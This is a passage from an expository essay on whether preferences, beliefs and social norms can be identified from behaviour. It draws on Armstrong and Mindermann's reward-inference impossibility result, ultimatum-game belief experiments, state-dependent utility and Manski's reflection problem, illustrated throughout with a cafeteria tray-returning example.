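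The proof is trivial, but it means that a second environment reveals much less than it seemed to in the previous section. There, the diner returned her tray less often once the staff cleared her table. This showed that she had wanted a tidy table, but only if she planned in the same way in both environments. Without this assumption, she may value returning trays and simply become careless when someone else is tidying up. Observing her in more environments cannot remove this ambiguity, although enough different environments can largely remove the one left by potential shaping.

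The ambiguity also matters to anyone who wants to help her. Suppose a helper must decide whether to return the tray for her, knowing only that her reward for each outcome lies between −1 and 1. The wrong decision could reduce her reward by as much as 2. Tossing a coin limits the worst expected loss to 1, and no strategy does better. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show more generally that, whatever the helper does, some reward function makes the expected loss at least half of the largest possible loss.

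### Three degenerate explanations

Suppose there is only one state, in which the diner has just finished lunch, and she always returns her tray. Armstrong and Mindermann give three ways to explain any policy, which apply to hers as follows.

| Planner | Reward for returning | Reward for leaving | Why she returns the tray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns the tray whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | The planner ignores rewards |
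| Greedy: picks the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | 1 is more than 0 |
| Anti-greedy: picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | −1 is less than 0 |

With more states, the greedy planner's reward function assigns 1 to whatever the agent does in each state and 0 to everything else. The anti-greedy planner's reward function is the negative of that. Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate, since they only restate the policy. But they have very different implications for the diner's welfare. According to the indifferent pair, nothing matters to her. According to the greedy pair, she gets what she wants at every lunch. According to the anti-greedy pair, she always picks the worst option for herself, so a friend should stop her.

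Noise in a diner's choices doesn't help identify her reward. If she returns her tray at 73% of lunches, she may be a softmax agent with a reward of 1 for returning it. She may equally have a reward of −1 and a planner that favours worse actions as strongly as the softmax agent favours better ones.

### Preferring simple explanations

Scientists often prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, and a planner that ignores rewards looks contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. This length depends on the programming language, and a language could be rigged to give the true pair a one-character program. They therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which a few basic operations take only short programs. These include applying a planner to a reward function, building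 the indifferent planner or the greedy planner's reward function from a policy, and reversing the signs of a planner and its reward function. Let c be the largest number of bits that these operations can add to a compatible pair's complexity when they turn it into one of the degenerate pairs or into its own negative.

Suppose c is 10 and the simplest compatible pair takes 1,000 bits. A program can run that pair to get the policy, then wrap the policy in an indifferent planner and attach a reward of zero. The result takes at most 1,010 bits. The same argument works for the other two degenerate pairs, so all three take at most c bits more than the simplest compatible pair.

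A similar argument applies to the true pair (p, R). The negative planner −p does with any reward function what p would do with that function's negative. Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so the pair (−p, −R) is also compatible with the behaviour. Reversing the signs adds at most c bits to the description, so simplicity barely distinguishes an agent who is good at getting what she wants from one who is equally good at avoiding what she wants.

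Both results are proved, given a reasonable language, but they leave some room for a simplicity prior. In the usual version, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so an explanation 10 bits longer is about 1,000 times less likely. If the true pair were the shortest, the prior could favour it strongly. But both pairs make the same predictions, so no behaviour could confirm that choice, and another reasonable language might reverse it.

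### Is the true explanation complicated?

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, and argue informally, that the true pair, meaning one that fits human judgments about rationality, is considerably more complex than the degenerate pairs. If so, a preference for simplicity would lead to the wrong explanation.

A full account of someone's planner would have to specify the size of every bias in every situation. In an experiment on anchoring, for example, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann add that judgments of rationality differ between cultures, between individuals and even within one person over time, so picking one decomposition takes information that the policy doesn't contain. People have also looked for a simple theory of human rationality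 for thousands of years without finding one.

These are good reasons to think that the true pair is complex, but the conjecture requires it to be more complex than the shortest description of the policy. Human behaviour is complex too, and the shortest program that reproduces it may work by computing what people want and how they go wrong. In that case the program would already contain the information about biases, and the true pair would be about as simple as any other. The conjecture therefore remains open, but the result about the opposite reward function holds whether or not the conjecture is true.

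Other measures of simplicity don't obviously work better. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that penalising slow programs fails, because the indifferent planner doesn't use the reward and so runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be similarly complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but an analyst could still meet this requirement by using the indifferent explanation in some states and the greedy one in the rest.

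### Norms as rewards, rules or mistakes

In the norm population of the cafeteria model, the walk to the rack costs 1 and the norm adds 2 to the log-odds of returning a tray. The model put both numbers into the diner's reward, but other decompositions are possible:

- She wants to comply. Complying is worth 2 to her and the walk costs 1, so her reward for returning the tray is 1, and her planner is softmax.
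- She obeys rules whatever the reward. Her reward for returning the tray is −1, because of the walk, and her planner adds 2 to the log-odds of anything the group thinks she ought to do.
- She makes a mistake. Her reward is again −1, but the thought of other people's opinions flusters her, and she often picks up the tray before considering whether she wants to.

If the norm's effect is proportional to her normative expectation in each case, then all three versions of her return 73% of trays when she thinks 80% of diners favour the rule, and 27% when she thinks nobody does. Changing her expectations can therefore show that her behaviour depends on them, but it can't show whether she wants to comply.

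How much this matters depends on the definition of a norm. Preferences, as Bicchieri defines them, are all-things-considered dispositions to choose, and she doesn't divide them into a reward and a planner. A diner who wants to comply and one who obeys rules regardless can both have the conditional preference that her definition of a norm requires. The flustered diner is a harder case, because it is doubtful whether she chooses anything all things considered. (Kripke's argument that people's dispositions include dispositions to make mistakes raises a related difficulty, discussed later.) Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem therefore threatens claims about what norm-followers want, or whether they would be better off without the norm, more than it threatens the claim that expectations affect conduct.

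### What "normative assumptions" means

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring rewards requires "normative assumptions". By this they mean assumptions about which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational, not social norms. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. For example, if the diner reaches the door and then comes back for her tray, most people would say she had forgotten it. That reading assumes she was correcting a mistake, rather than making one or changing her mind.

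People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong. The theorem applies to human observers too, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions of this kind. A later post, *preferences as an instinctive stance*, compares attributing preferences with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which an observer treats something as having beliefs and desires in order to predict it. An observer who attributes preferences in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense wants to know what would satisfy the person, so perfect predictions aren't enough. The rest of this section calls these assumptions *rationality assumptions*, to distinguish them from norms and normative expectations.

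### Restricting the planner

The theorem allows the planner to be any function, so an obvious reply is to restrict which planners are allowed. Suppose the diner is a softmax agent, but the analyst doesn't know how precisely she chooses. If β is her precision and r is her reward for returning the tray rather than leaving it, the log-odds of returning it are βr. A return rate of 73% means that βr = 1. If we rule out perverse planners, which have negative β, then r must be positive, so she prefers to return the tray. We still can't tell how strong her preference is, since r could be 1 with β = 1, or 0.1 with β = 10.

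If the planner also has a fixed pull b towards obeying the rule, the log-odds become βr + b, and the sign of r is no longer identified. Paying her known amounts to return the tray would reveal β if she valued the money at face value, but it would still reveal only the sum of βr and b. This is again the problem of separating a taste from a penalty, except that the term to be separated, b, is now in the planner.

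An analyst who assumes less about how an agent plans can infer less about its reward from its behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an agent that is still learning to act well. If the analyst knows only that the agent is a *no-regret* learner, meaning roughly that its average shortfall from the best fixed policy shrinks to zero, its behaviour generally reveals only its preferred action in each state.

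*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates a richer planner. Language models played three social dilemmas, such as contributing to a public good, with a partner whose rule they had been told. The planner has five parameters: precision, discounting of later rounds, the chance of looking only one round ahead, a tendency to repeat the last action, and a rate of random lapses. A low contribution may mean that a language model cares little about its partner or that it plans badly, and the more the estimates attribute to one explanation, the less they attribute to the other. The priors favour nearly optimal planning, so the method attributes behaviour to a bias only if the data support it.

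The data can reveal a tendency to repeat actions, which resembles a habit, because the previous action varies from round to round. A constant pull towards obeying a rule doesn't vary, so the data can't reveal it in this way. Abels and colleagues checked their estimates of preferences by instructing the models to have particular priorities. The estimated priorities correlated well with the instructed ones, at 0.87 to 0.92 depending on the game. But when the models were instructed to care only about the environment, the average estimated weight on it was 0.99 in one game and 0.42 in another. The models may not have acted on the instructions in the second game, or the assumed planner may have been wrong there, and it's impossible to tell which from the choices alone.

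Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no realistic model of how human preferences lead to behaviour will be free of error, so they study how much error an inference can tolerate. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, summarise one of Skalse and Abate's earlier results as showing that an analyst who wrongly assumes a softmax planner will still draw the right conclusions about which policies are optimal only if the agent takes optimal actions most often. The flustered diner violates this condition because she would rather leave her tray but returns it at 73% of lunches. The analyst would therefore get the sign of her reward wrong.

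### Sharing a planner across agents

Observing several agents can help if they all plan alike. Suppose one diner always returns her tray and another, in the same situation, always leaves his. If they share a planner, it can't be the indifferent one, because it must respond to a difference in their rewards. But the greedy explanation still fits, with a different reward function for each diner. The negative of the true explanation also fits, since reversing the shared planner and everyone's rewards leaves all their behaviour unchanged. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) make the same point in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* about a single person who uses one planner for many tasks.

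Assuming that everyone plans alike also creates a problem for identifying norms. Any difference in behaviour between two groups in the same circumstances must then come from their rewards. An analyst who compares a tidy cafeteria with a messy one would conclude that the diners want different things, because the assumption rules out that one group obeys rules more automatically.

### Assuming near-rationality

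Assuming that people are reasonably good at getting what they want rules out the anti-greedy planner. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested this assumption with simulated agents that moved around grids containing a few rewarding or unpleasant squares. Some agents were optimal, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation. A neural network learned the planner and the rewards together from the agents' policies. The researchers trained one version of the network from scratch and another to imitate an optimal agent first, so that it started close to rationality.

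The table shows the results for agents that were in fact optimal. "Reward recovered" is the share of the maximum reward that someone would get by acting on the inferred rewards. "Actions predicted" is the network's accuracy on new grids with the same rewards but different walls.

| Method | Reward recovered | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Assume an optimal planner | 87% | 61% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 62% |
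| Learn both, starting near rationality | 89% | 64% |
| Learn both, starting from scratch | 3% | 72% |

The network that started from scratch predicted behaviour best but recovered almost none of the reward. An analyst who judged the methods by their predictions would have chosen the one that was worst at recovering the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead one to expect this, since a good fit to behaviour is no evidence that a method correctly separates what the agent wants from its mistakes.

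Assuming near-rationality isn't enough by itself, though. A diner who is rewarded for whatever she does is perfectly rational, so the assumption doesn't rule out the greedy pair's reward function. The experiment avoided this problem with the state-only assumption from the previous section, which is sensible for a grid but excludes norms about acts. Near-rationality also favours the explanation that the diner wants to comply over the explanation that she is flustered. That may well be right, but the analyst has assumed it rather than learned it from her behaviour.

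### Learning biases from known goals

If the analyst already knows what someone wants in certain tasks, he can learn her planner from her behaviour in those tasks and then use it to infer what she wants elsewhere. In chess, for instance, a blunder shows a flaw in the player's planning because the analyst knows she wants to win. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues recovered 90% of the available reward in this way, averaged over all their simulated agents, compared with 80% when they assumed a softmax planner and 67% when they assumed an optimal one. Replacing an exact planner with a neural network reduced the reward recovered. For optimal agents, an exact model recovered 98%, while the network that learned from known rewards recovered 87%.

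Schwarzer and colleagues skip the planner and train a network to map behaviour directly to rewards, using examples in which the rewards are known. They prove that, given enough data and a sufficiently flexible network, the method approaches the best inference that the behaviour allows. On the 2019 grid benchmark, it came close to the maximum score for every type of agent. It also worked when the demonstrator made no attempt to achieve the goal. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to pick up an object and move it to a destination, but the demonstrations only showed the arm reaching towards the destination. A robot trained on the inferred rewards got 82% of the way to the goal on average, against 90% for one trained on the true rewards.

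The proof requires that rewards lead to behaviour in the same way in the training examples as in the new cases. People may well have different biases in different kinds of task, as Shah, Gundotra and colleagues acknowledge. Suitable training examples are also hard to find for norms. An experimenter could pay people to leave their trays and treat the payment as their goal, but this would assume that they didn't also care about a norm against leaving trays, and the analyst is trying to find out whether they do.

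### Looking inside the agent

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that evidence about how an agent reaches a decision could help where its actions do not. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand that loses only if he holds the last two tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want to win the money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. The two motives are exact opposites in this situation, but both lead her to call.

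An observer who could see the algorithm Alice uses to decide could tell what she wants. If she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, she wants the money. If she estimates that chance from Bob's manner and calls when it is below one half, she wants him to win. Watching her play when she knows Bob's hand would also help, but only if the observer makes assumptions about her rationality, for instance that she doesn't try to lose whenever she knows the cards.

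A record of someone's internal calculations is not behavioural data as defined here, and it would also need interpreting. The observer can read Alice's algorithm only because its variables have names such as "cards" and "chance of winning", and brain activity has no such labels. To find out from a diner's brain whether she is following a rule about trays, a scientist would first have to know which activity represents the rule, which her wish to be liked, and which the walk to the rack.

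## Beliefs and preferences that lead to the same choice

A rational diner's behaviour can still be hard to interpret if the analyst doesn't know what she believes. In the cafeteria model, her return rate depends partly on p, her estimate of the chance of a fine. The analyst could look up how often the management fines people, but the diner has probably never seen those figures, and her estimate may be very different. Economists have studied this problem most closely in a bargaining experiment, where people may make a generous offer out of a sense of fairness or because they fear a refusal.

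### The ultimatum game

In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed. If he rejects, neither gets anything.

Suppose a proposer has 100 to divide and offers 40. She may think that 40 is the least a decent person would give, and would offer it even to someone who was sure to accept anything. Or she may want as much money as possible, and believe that an offer of 20 has a 50% chance of being accepted and an offer of 40 has a 90% chance. Her expected gain is 0.5 × 80 = 40 if she offers 20, and 0.9 × 60 = 54 if she offers 40. Offering half would bring her only 50, even if the responder were certain to accept. Either motive would lead her to offer 40 every time the game is repeated, unless her beliefs change.

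Proposers often offer an even split, and experimental economists have taken this as evidence that many people prefer fairness. *Identification of decision rules in experiments on simple games* (Manski, 2002) drew attention to the identification problem in this inference. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) illustrates it with six types of proposer. Three care only about their own payoff, and three care about the product of the two players' payoffs, a strong form of fairness. The three types in each group hold different beliefs about responders. With 100 to divide, their best offers are as follows.

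| Believed chance of acceptance | Best offer if self-interested | Best offer if fair |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 50% to 100% as the offer rises from 0 to 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Rises from 0% to 100% as the offer rises from 0 to 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Rises from 0% to 100% as the offer rises from 0 to 100 | 50 | 67 |

Four of the six types offer 50. Offers still give some information about preferences, since only a self-interested proposer offers 25 and only a fair one offers 67. But if 10% of proposers offered 25, 80% offered 50 and 10% offered 67, anywhere from 10% to 90% of them could be self-interested.

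Responses are easier to interpret than offers. Castillo, Cross and Freer note in *Nonparametric Utility Theory in Strategic Settings* that responders face no uncertainty, so their choices depend only on their preferences. Turning down a certain 20 rules out pure self-interest. But the responder may dislike unequal outcomes or may be punishing the proposer for breaking a rule about sharing.

Castillo and colleagues also show that weak assumptions about beliefs make proposals testable. They assume that people like any change that raises their own payoff at least as much as it raises the other player's, and that proposers expect responders to share this preference. A proposer's choices across games with different stakes should then be consistent with a single ranking of the possible divisions. In the experiment, 69 of 83 proposers passed this test. This supports the view that proposers act on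 some stable combination of preferences and beliefs, but doesn't show which one.

### Assuming that beliefs are correct

Economists usually deal with the problem by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that people know the objective probabilities, given the information they have. The analyst can then measure how often responders accept each offer, assume that proposers know these rates, and work out the proposers' preferences.

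This settles the matter by assumption. An experimenter who wants to learn how many people are fair or selfish has to suppose that the proposers already know. Castillo and Cross (2004) object to the assumption for this reason in *Inferring decision processes from economic experiments*. Manski argues that ordinary people, like economists, have to learn probabilities from limited data. Labour economists disagree about how much schooling raises earnings, so teenagers are unlikely to know. A wrong assumption about their beliefs can also lead to wrong conclusions about their preferences. If young people ignore their own ability when they estimate the returns to schooling, an economist who assumes that they take it into account may wrongly conclude that they don't care about the returns.

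Even correct beliefs may not be enough to identify people's preferences from their choices. If every proposer in Manski's example holds the middle belief in the table, and that belief is correct, fair and self-interested proposers still make the same offer.

The economists Bohren, Haggag, Imas and Pope describe the same ambiguity in discrimination. An employer might pay up to 100 a day for a worker from one group but only 90 for a worker from another, even though workers in both groups produce 100 a day on average. He may dislike working with the second group enough to give up 10 a day to avoid it, or he may wrongly believe that its members produce only 90. His hiring decisions are the same at every wage in both cases. An analyst who assumes that employers' beliefs are accurate will attribute the whole difference to distaste. If the cause is a mistaken belief, showing the employer records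 of what workers produce could end the discrimination.

### State-dependent utility

The ambiguity arises in decision theory generally, because probabilities and utilities enter choices as a product. Let P(s) be the probability that a person gives to state s of the world, and u(x, s) the utility of outcome x in that state. An action f with outcome f(s) in state s has expected utility

Σ P(s) u(f(s), s).

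An analyst can multiply the probability of each state s by any positive number λ(s), scale the results so that they add up to one, and divide each utility in that state by λ(s). This changes all expected utilities by the same factor, so the person's choices stay the same. An analyst who allows *state-dependent utility*, meaning that the value of an outcome may differ between states, therefore cannot identify the person's probabilities from her choices.

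Suppose the diner would pay at most 20 cents for a ticket worth one euro if an inspector visits the cafeteria today. If a euro is worth the same to her either way, she thinks the chance of a visit is 20%. But money may matter more to her when there is an inspector to fine her. If a euro is worth twice as much to her on those days, the same bet implies a probability of 1/9, since (1/9) × 2 × 0.80 = (8/9) × 0.20. Further small bets on the inspector's visit would not show which of the two probabilities she believes.

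Leonard Savage's theorem of 1954 avoids this problem only by adopting a convention about utility that choices can't confirm. Savage assumed that a person can rank all possible actions, including many that nobody will ever offer her, and that her ranking satisfies certain axioms. She then chooses as if she maximised expected utility. Two of the axioms require that she rank outcomes the same way in every state, and that the prize not affect which event she would rather bet on. These axioms exclude someone who prefers an umbrella to an ice cream only when it rains, but not someone to whom everything matters twice as much when it rains. Savage's convention is to give each outcome the same utility in every state, and without it her choices would be consistent with more than one set of probabilities.

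It isn't always clear which outcomes should count as constant, either. If the states are exchange rates, a prize of 100 euros is constant in euros but varies in dollars, so an analyst who treats the dollar as constant will infer different probabilities from the same bets than one who treats the euro as constant. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler give axioms under which utility may depend on the event and the probabilities are not unique. They then use economic theory to argue for picking one set.

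Savage's axioms also place no limits on what a person believes. As Manski points out, they don't imply that her expectations are correct.

In the cafeteria model, the threat of a fine enters as pF, so a 20% chance of losing 10 has the same effect as a 10% chance of losing 20. The analyst can at least read the amount of a cash fine on the sign, but has no such figure for a glare from another diner.

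### Asking proposers what they expect

Another approach is to ask people for their beliefs, which goes beyond behavioural data as defined here. Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008) did this in *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population using Experimental Decisions*, using an internet panel of about 2,000 Dutch households. They analysed the choices of 377 proposers in an ultimatum game over 1,000 points, worth ten euros. Proposers chose from eight offers, ranging from nothing to everything, with the even split deliberately left out so that they had to give more or less than half. Another 335 people said which of the eight offers they would accept.

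After choosing, the proposers estimated how many people out of 100 would accept each offer or, in about half of the cases, how many would reject it. The researchers estimated that the wording moved answers about an offer of nothing by 16 percentage points in each direction, but answers about an offer of 450 by only 3. They assumed the true belief lay midway between the answers to the two wordings.

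The table compares the actual acceptance rates with the estimated beliefs of the model's reference group. Age, education and other background characteristics made no significant difference to beliefs. The last two columns give a proposer's expected gain from each offer, first at the actual rates and then at the believed ones.

| Offer | Actual acceptance | Believed acceptance | Expected gain, actual rates | Expected gain, believed rates |
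|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3% | 10.7% | 53 | 107 |
| 150 | 15.5% | 31.1% | 132 | 264 |
| 300 | 31.7% | 41.9% | 222 | 293 |
| 450 | 93.2% | 54.3% | 513 | 299 |
| 550 | 91.6% | 58.8% | 412 | 265 |
| 700 | 68.3% | 49.0% | 205 | 147 |
| 850 | 58.1% | 44.0% | 87 | 66 |
| 1,000 | 54.9% | 33.9% | 0 | 0 |

Proposers overestimated how often responders would accept low offers and greatly underestimated how often they would accept nearly equal ones. They expected some responders to refuse very generous offers, and 43% did.

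These errors change what the offers imply about proposers' preferences. At the actual rates, offering 450 earns more than twice as much as offering 300, so a purely selfish proposer would strongly prefer it. At the rates proposers expected, the two offers earn almost the same. Yet 39% of proposers offered 450 and only 4% offered 300, which suggests that many of them disliked taking so much more than the other player.

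Bellemare and colleagues estimated one model using the stated beliefs and another assuming that everyone knew the actual acceptance rates. In both models, proposers care about money but may dislike having less or more than the other player. The two models fitted the overall distribution of offers about equally well, but the one that assumed correct beliefs fitted worse for people under 35. It predicted that 12% of them would offer 150, but fewer than 2% did.

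The result was much clearer in the *dictator game*, where the other player has to accept whatever he gets, so beliefs about acceptance don't matter. Bellemare and colleagues randomly assigned 260 other panel members to be dictators, and used the preferences estimated from the ultimatum game to predict what these dictators would give. A supplement to the article (2008) contains the full predictions of the model with correct beliefs.

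| Amount given | Actual dictators | Predicted from stated beliefs | Predicted from correct beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.3% | 6.9% | 67.1% |
| 150 | 1.5% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| 300 | 10.8% | 10.7% | 0.0% |
| 450 | 51.1% | 44.2% | 2.0% |
| 550 | 25.0% | 31.1% | 28.5% |
| 700 or more | 4.2% | 3.2% | 2.2% |

The model that assumed correct beliefs predicted that two thirds of dictators would give nothing, but only 7% did. This is probably because self-interest is enough to explain why people avoid low offers at the actual acceptance rates, so we can infer little from the ultimatum data about how they would feel about keeping everything. An analyst who looked only at the overall fit in the ultimatum game would have had no reason to reject this model.

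The stated beliefs also helped separate the motives behind similar offers. In simulations of men without jobs, the better model predicted that young, highly educated proposers would make nearly equal offers mainly because they feared rejection, while older, less educated proposers would do so because they disliked inequality.

The proposers earned nothing for accuracy, so they may have invented beliefs to justify their offers. A smaller experiment gives some reassurance. In *Bounding Preference Parameters under Different Assumptions About Beliefs*, Bellemare, Bissonnette and Kröger (2010) asked 38 students whether to invest six dollars with a partner, who would receive double the amount and could return some of it. The investors' stated beliefs about partners didn't differ significantly from those of observers who had no decision to justify.

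We can also learn little about preferences from the choices in this experiment without data on beliefs. Of the 38 students, 24 invested. The researchers' model includes a taste for investing apart from the money it brings, such as a wish to help the partner. If we set the weight on money at the value they estimated and allow students to believe anything the game permits, this taste could lie anywhere from about −1.1 to 1.7, measured relative to the noise in choices. The data would then be compatible with students wanting to help the partner or not wanting to. If we instead assume that the students' beliefs were correct, they all have the same beliefs, so we can work out how the taste depends on the weight on money but can't identify either. With the students' stated beliefs, which varied, the estimated taste was 0.57.

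### Agents with an unknown world model

Even an agent with a known goal and correct beliefs about its current environment may be unpredictable when the environment changes. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study agents that choose the best action according to an internal model of cause and effect. They assume that these agents correctly predict the results of their actions in the environment where the analyst observes them.

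Their example is a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B, and wants patients to recover. A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%, and 40% of patients have good blood pressure. Two different models of the disease fit everything the analyst has seen. But if every patient took another drug that gave them good blood pressure, the two models would imply different best treatments.

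| | Success of A | Success of B |
|---|---|---|
| In the observed environment | 40% | 60% |
| With the new drug, according to model 1 | 20% | 80% |
| With the new drug, according to model 2 | 80% | 40% |

The models make the same predictions for patients whose blood pressure was already good, but different predictions for how the other patients would respond if a drug changed their blood pressure. Nobody has observed those responses. The analyst doesn't know which model the system has learned, so they can't predict which treatment it will choose.

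Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when behaviour is enough to rule out an action after a change of this kind. This depends partly on how common the new condition already was. If 90% of patients had had good blood pressure, and B had worked for 90% of them and A for only 30%, the remaining patients would have been too few to make A the better choice, and the system would certainly have chosen B. Observing an agent in several environments narrows the possibilities further. But no action can be ruled out if the agent knows only that something will change and the analyst doesn't know how it imagines the change, or if the agent's real goal may be unrelated to the one the analyst measures.

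Some beliefs remain hidden even without any change. Bellot and colleagues count an agent as intending to be fair to someone if it believes the outcome would have been the same if that person had belonged to another group. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with this belief.

The diner's case is similar. She may know exactly what happens at lunch when a supervisor is in the room. If he leaves, her behaviour will depend on whether she thinks the other diners themselves disapproved of abandoned trays or were only following his lead. If he was always there before, her past behaviour may fit either belief.

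### Fear of sanctions and respect for rules

A responder who rejects a low offer gives up money to punish the proposer, so fear of rejection is fear of a sanction. The dictator game removes that sanction, yet about 76% of the Dutch dictators gave 450 or 550, compared with 92% of the ultimatum proposers. Fear of rejection therefore explains only a small part of the nearly equal offers. The dictators may have had a taste for equality or may have been following a norm of sharing equally. The model of Bellemare and colleagues includes only the two players' payoffs, so both would appear in it as aversion to inequality.

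Fear of a sanction depends on a belief about what will happen to the person who breaks the rule. Respect for the rule doesn't depend on that belief, but on Bicchieri's account it does depend on beliefs about what others do and what they think one should do. The two motives are hard to separate because the same cues often strengthen both. Suppose the cafeteria puts up a sign asking people to return their trays, and the return rate rises from 50% to 73%, an increase of 1 in the log-odds. With F = 10, the sign may have raised the diner's estimate of the chance of a fine from 0.1 to 0.2. With k = 2.5, it may instead have raised her estimate of the share of diners who support the rule, from 0.4 to 0.8. Either change would add 1 to the log-odds. The sign doesn't satisfy the exclusion restriction that an analyst would need, because it can affect behaviour through both beliefs.

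Asking the diner about both beliefs might help, if her answers are reliable. With informal sanctions, though, the two beliefs are connected, because the people who think she ought to return her tray are also the ones who might glare at her. If she expects half of them to glare, any change in how many such people she thinks there are also changes the number of glares she expects. The coefficient k could then measure her respect for the rule, her dislike of being glared at, or both. Letting her leave unseen would help separate them, but only if the analyst knew that she believed nobody was watching.

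## Inferring a norm from the way a group's behaviour moves together

So far the analyst has mostly watched one diner at a time. Records from many cafeterias also show whether people who eat together behave alike. Suppose that nearly everyone returns their trays in one office building, and hardly anyone does in the building across the street. The difference might reflect a norm in the first building, but the analyst needs strong assumptions even to show that the diners influence each other. Economists study inferences of this kind under the name *peer effects*.

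### Why people in a group act alike

Manski (2000), in *Economic Analysis of Social Interactions*, separates three explanations for why members of a group behave alike. In an *endogenous interaction*, a person's behaviour depends on how the rest of the group behaves. In a *contextual interaction*, it depends on characteristics that the other members already had, such as age or income. With *correlated effects*, people behave alike without influencing one another, because they have similar characteristics or face the same institutions.

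In an endogenous interaction, a diner may return her tray because her colleagues return theirs. In a contextual interaction, she may return it because she eats among senior staff and wants to look neat, whatever they do with their own trays. There may also be correlated effects, such as the firm hiring tidy people and keeping the rack next to the door. When colleagues share a background, the diner may therefore be tidy because of her own background or because of theirs.

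Only the endogenous interaction makes her conduct depend on what others do, which is part of what Bicchieri's definition of a norm requires.

### The reflection problem

Let y be the number of trays a diner returns in a month, and x the number of years she has worked for the firm. Let m and X be the averages of y and x over everyone in her cafeteria. Suppose that

y = a + bm + gX + dx + error,

where b measures the endogenous interaction, g the contextual one and d the effect of her own years of service. Assume also that b is below 1 and that the errors average out to zero in every cafeteria, so that no unrecorded difference between cafeterias, such as a strict supervisor, affects the results.

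The mean m is itself made up of the diners' behaviour. Averaging the equation over a cafeteria gives m = a + bm + gX + dX, and solving for m gives

m = [a + (g + d)X] / (1 − b).

Substituting this into the first equation makes the coefficient on X equal to g + b(g + d)/(1 − b), which simplifies to (g + bd)/(1 − b). Hence

y = a/(1 − b) + [(g + bd)/(1 − b)]X + dx + error.

An endless record identifies only three numbers (the intercept, the coefficient on X and d), but the model has four unknowns. Suppose the intercept is 0 and both d and the coefficient on X are 1. Then any b and g that satisfy g = 1 − 2b fit the data. Diners may be copying each other's trays regardless of how long their colleagues have served (b = 0.5, g = 0), or they may be ignoring the trays and responding only to their colleagues' length of service (b = 0, g = 1).

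| Diner | Trays if b = 0.5, g = 0 | Trays if b = 0, g = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average diner where X = 2 | 0.5 × 4 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Diner with 3 years where X = 2 | 0.5 × 4 + 3 = 5 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Average diner where X = 5 | 0.5 × 10 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| Diner with 3 years where X = 5 | 0.5 × 10 + 3 = 8 | 5 + 3 = 8 |

Manski named this the *reflection problem* in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993). He explained the name in a later lecture, *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006). Someone who knew nothing about optics and saw a person and their mirror image move together could not tell whether the image caused the person's movements or reflected them, however many people and mirrors they watched.

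The two explanations do predict different effects from an intervention. Suppose reminders go to half the diners, who would each return two more trays a month if nobody else changed. The average rises by 1 if b = 0. It rises by 2 if b = 0.5, because diners without a reminder each return one more tray and those with a reminder each return three more.

Even the coefficient on X can't always be estimated. If every cafeteria has the same average length of service, X never varies. If each cafeteria serves only people who joined in the same year, x always equals X, so their effects can't be separated. The 1993 article concludes that the prospects for inference are better when the variables that define groups are moderately related to those that affect behaviour directly. If the cafeterias may also differ in unrecorded ways, the analyst can't distinguish the effect of X from those differences.

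### Who belongs to the group

The derivation also assumed that the analyst knows who influences whom. Suppose an analyst suspects that people imitate others with the same star sign, and finds that Leos return 9 trays a month on average and Virgos 7. A regression of each diner's returns on the average for her sign will have a slope of exactly 1, because diners whose sign averages 9 return 9 on average, and those whose sign averages 7 return 7. The same would happen with any grouping. Manski points out that a researcher who suspects endogenous interactions within some group can't be proved wrong with data on behaviour alone.

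Manski (1991), in a working paper with the same title as the 1993 article, gives an example from schools. If a researcher assumes that pupils compare themselves with others of the same ability and ethnicity, the data will be consistent with pupils matching their group's achievement and ability having no direct effect. If the researcher assumes that pupils compare themselves with everyone of their ethnicity, and that ability and ethnicity may both affect achievement directly, the same data can be consistent with no group influence.

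This is a serious difficulty for norms, because Bicchieri defines a norm relative to a reference network. Before estimating anything, the analyst has to know whether the diner cares about the people at her table, in her department or in the whole building.

### What restores identification

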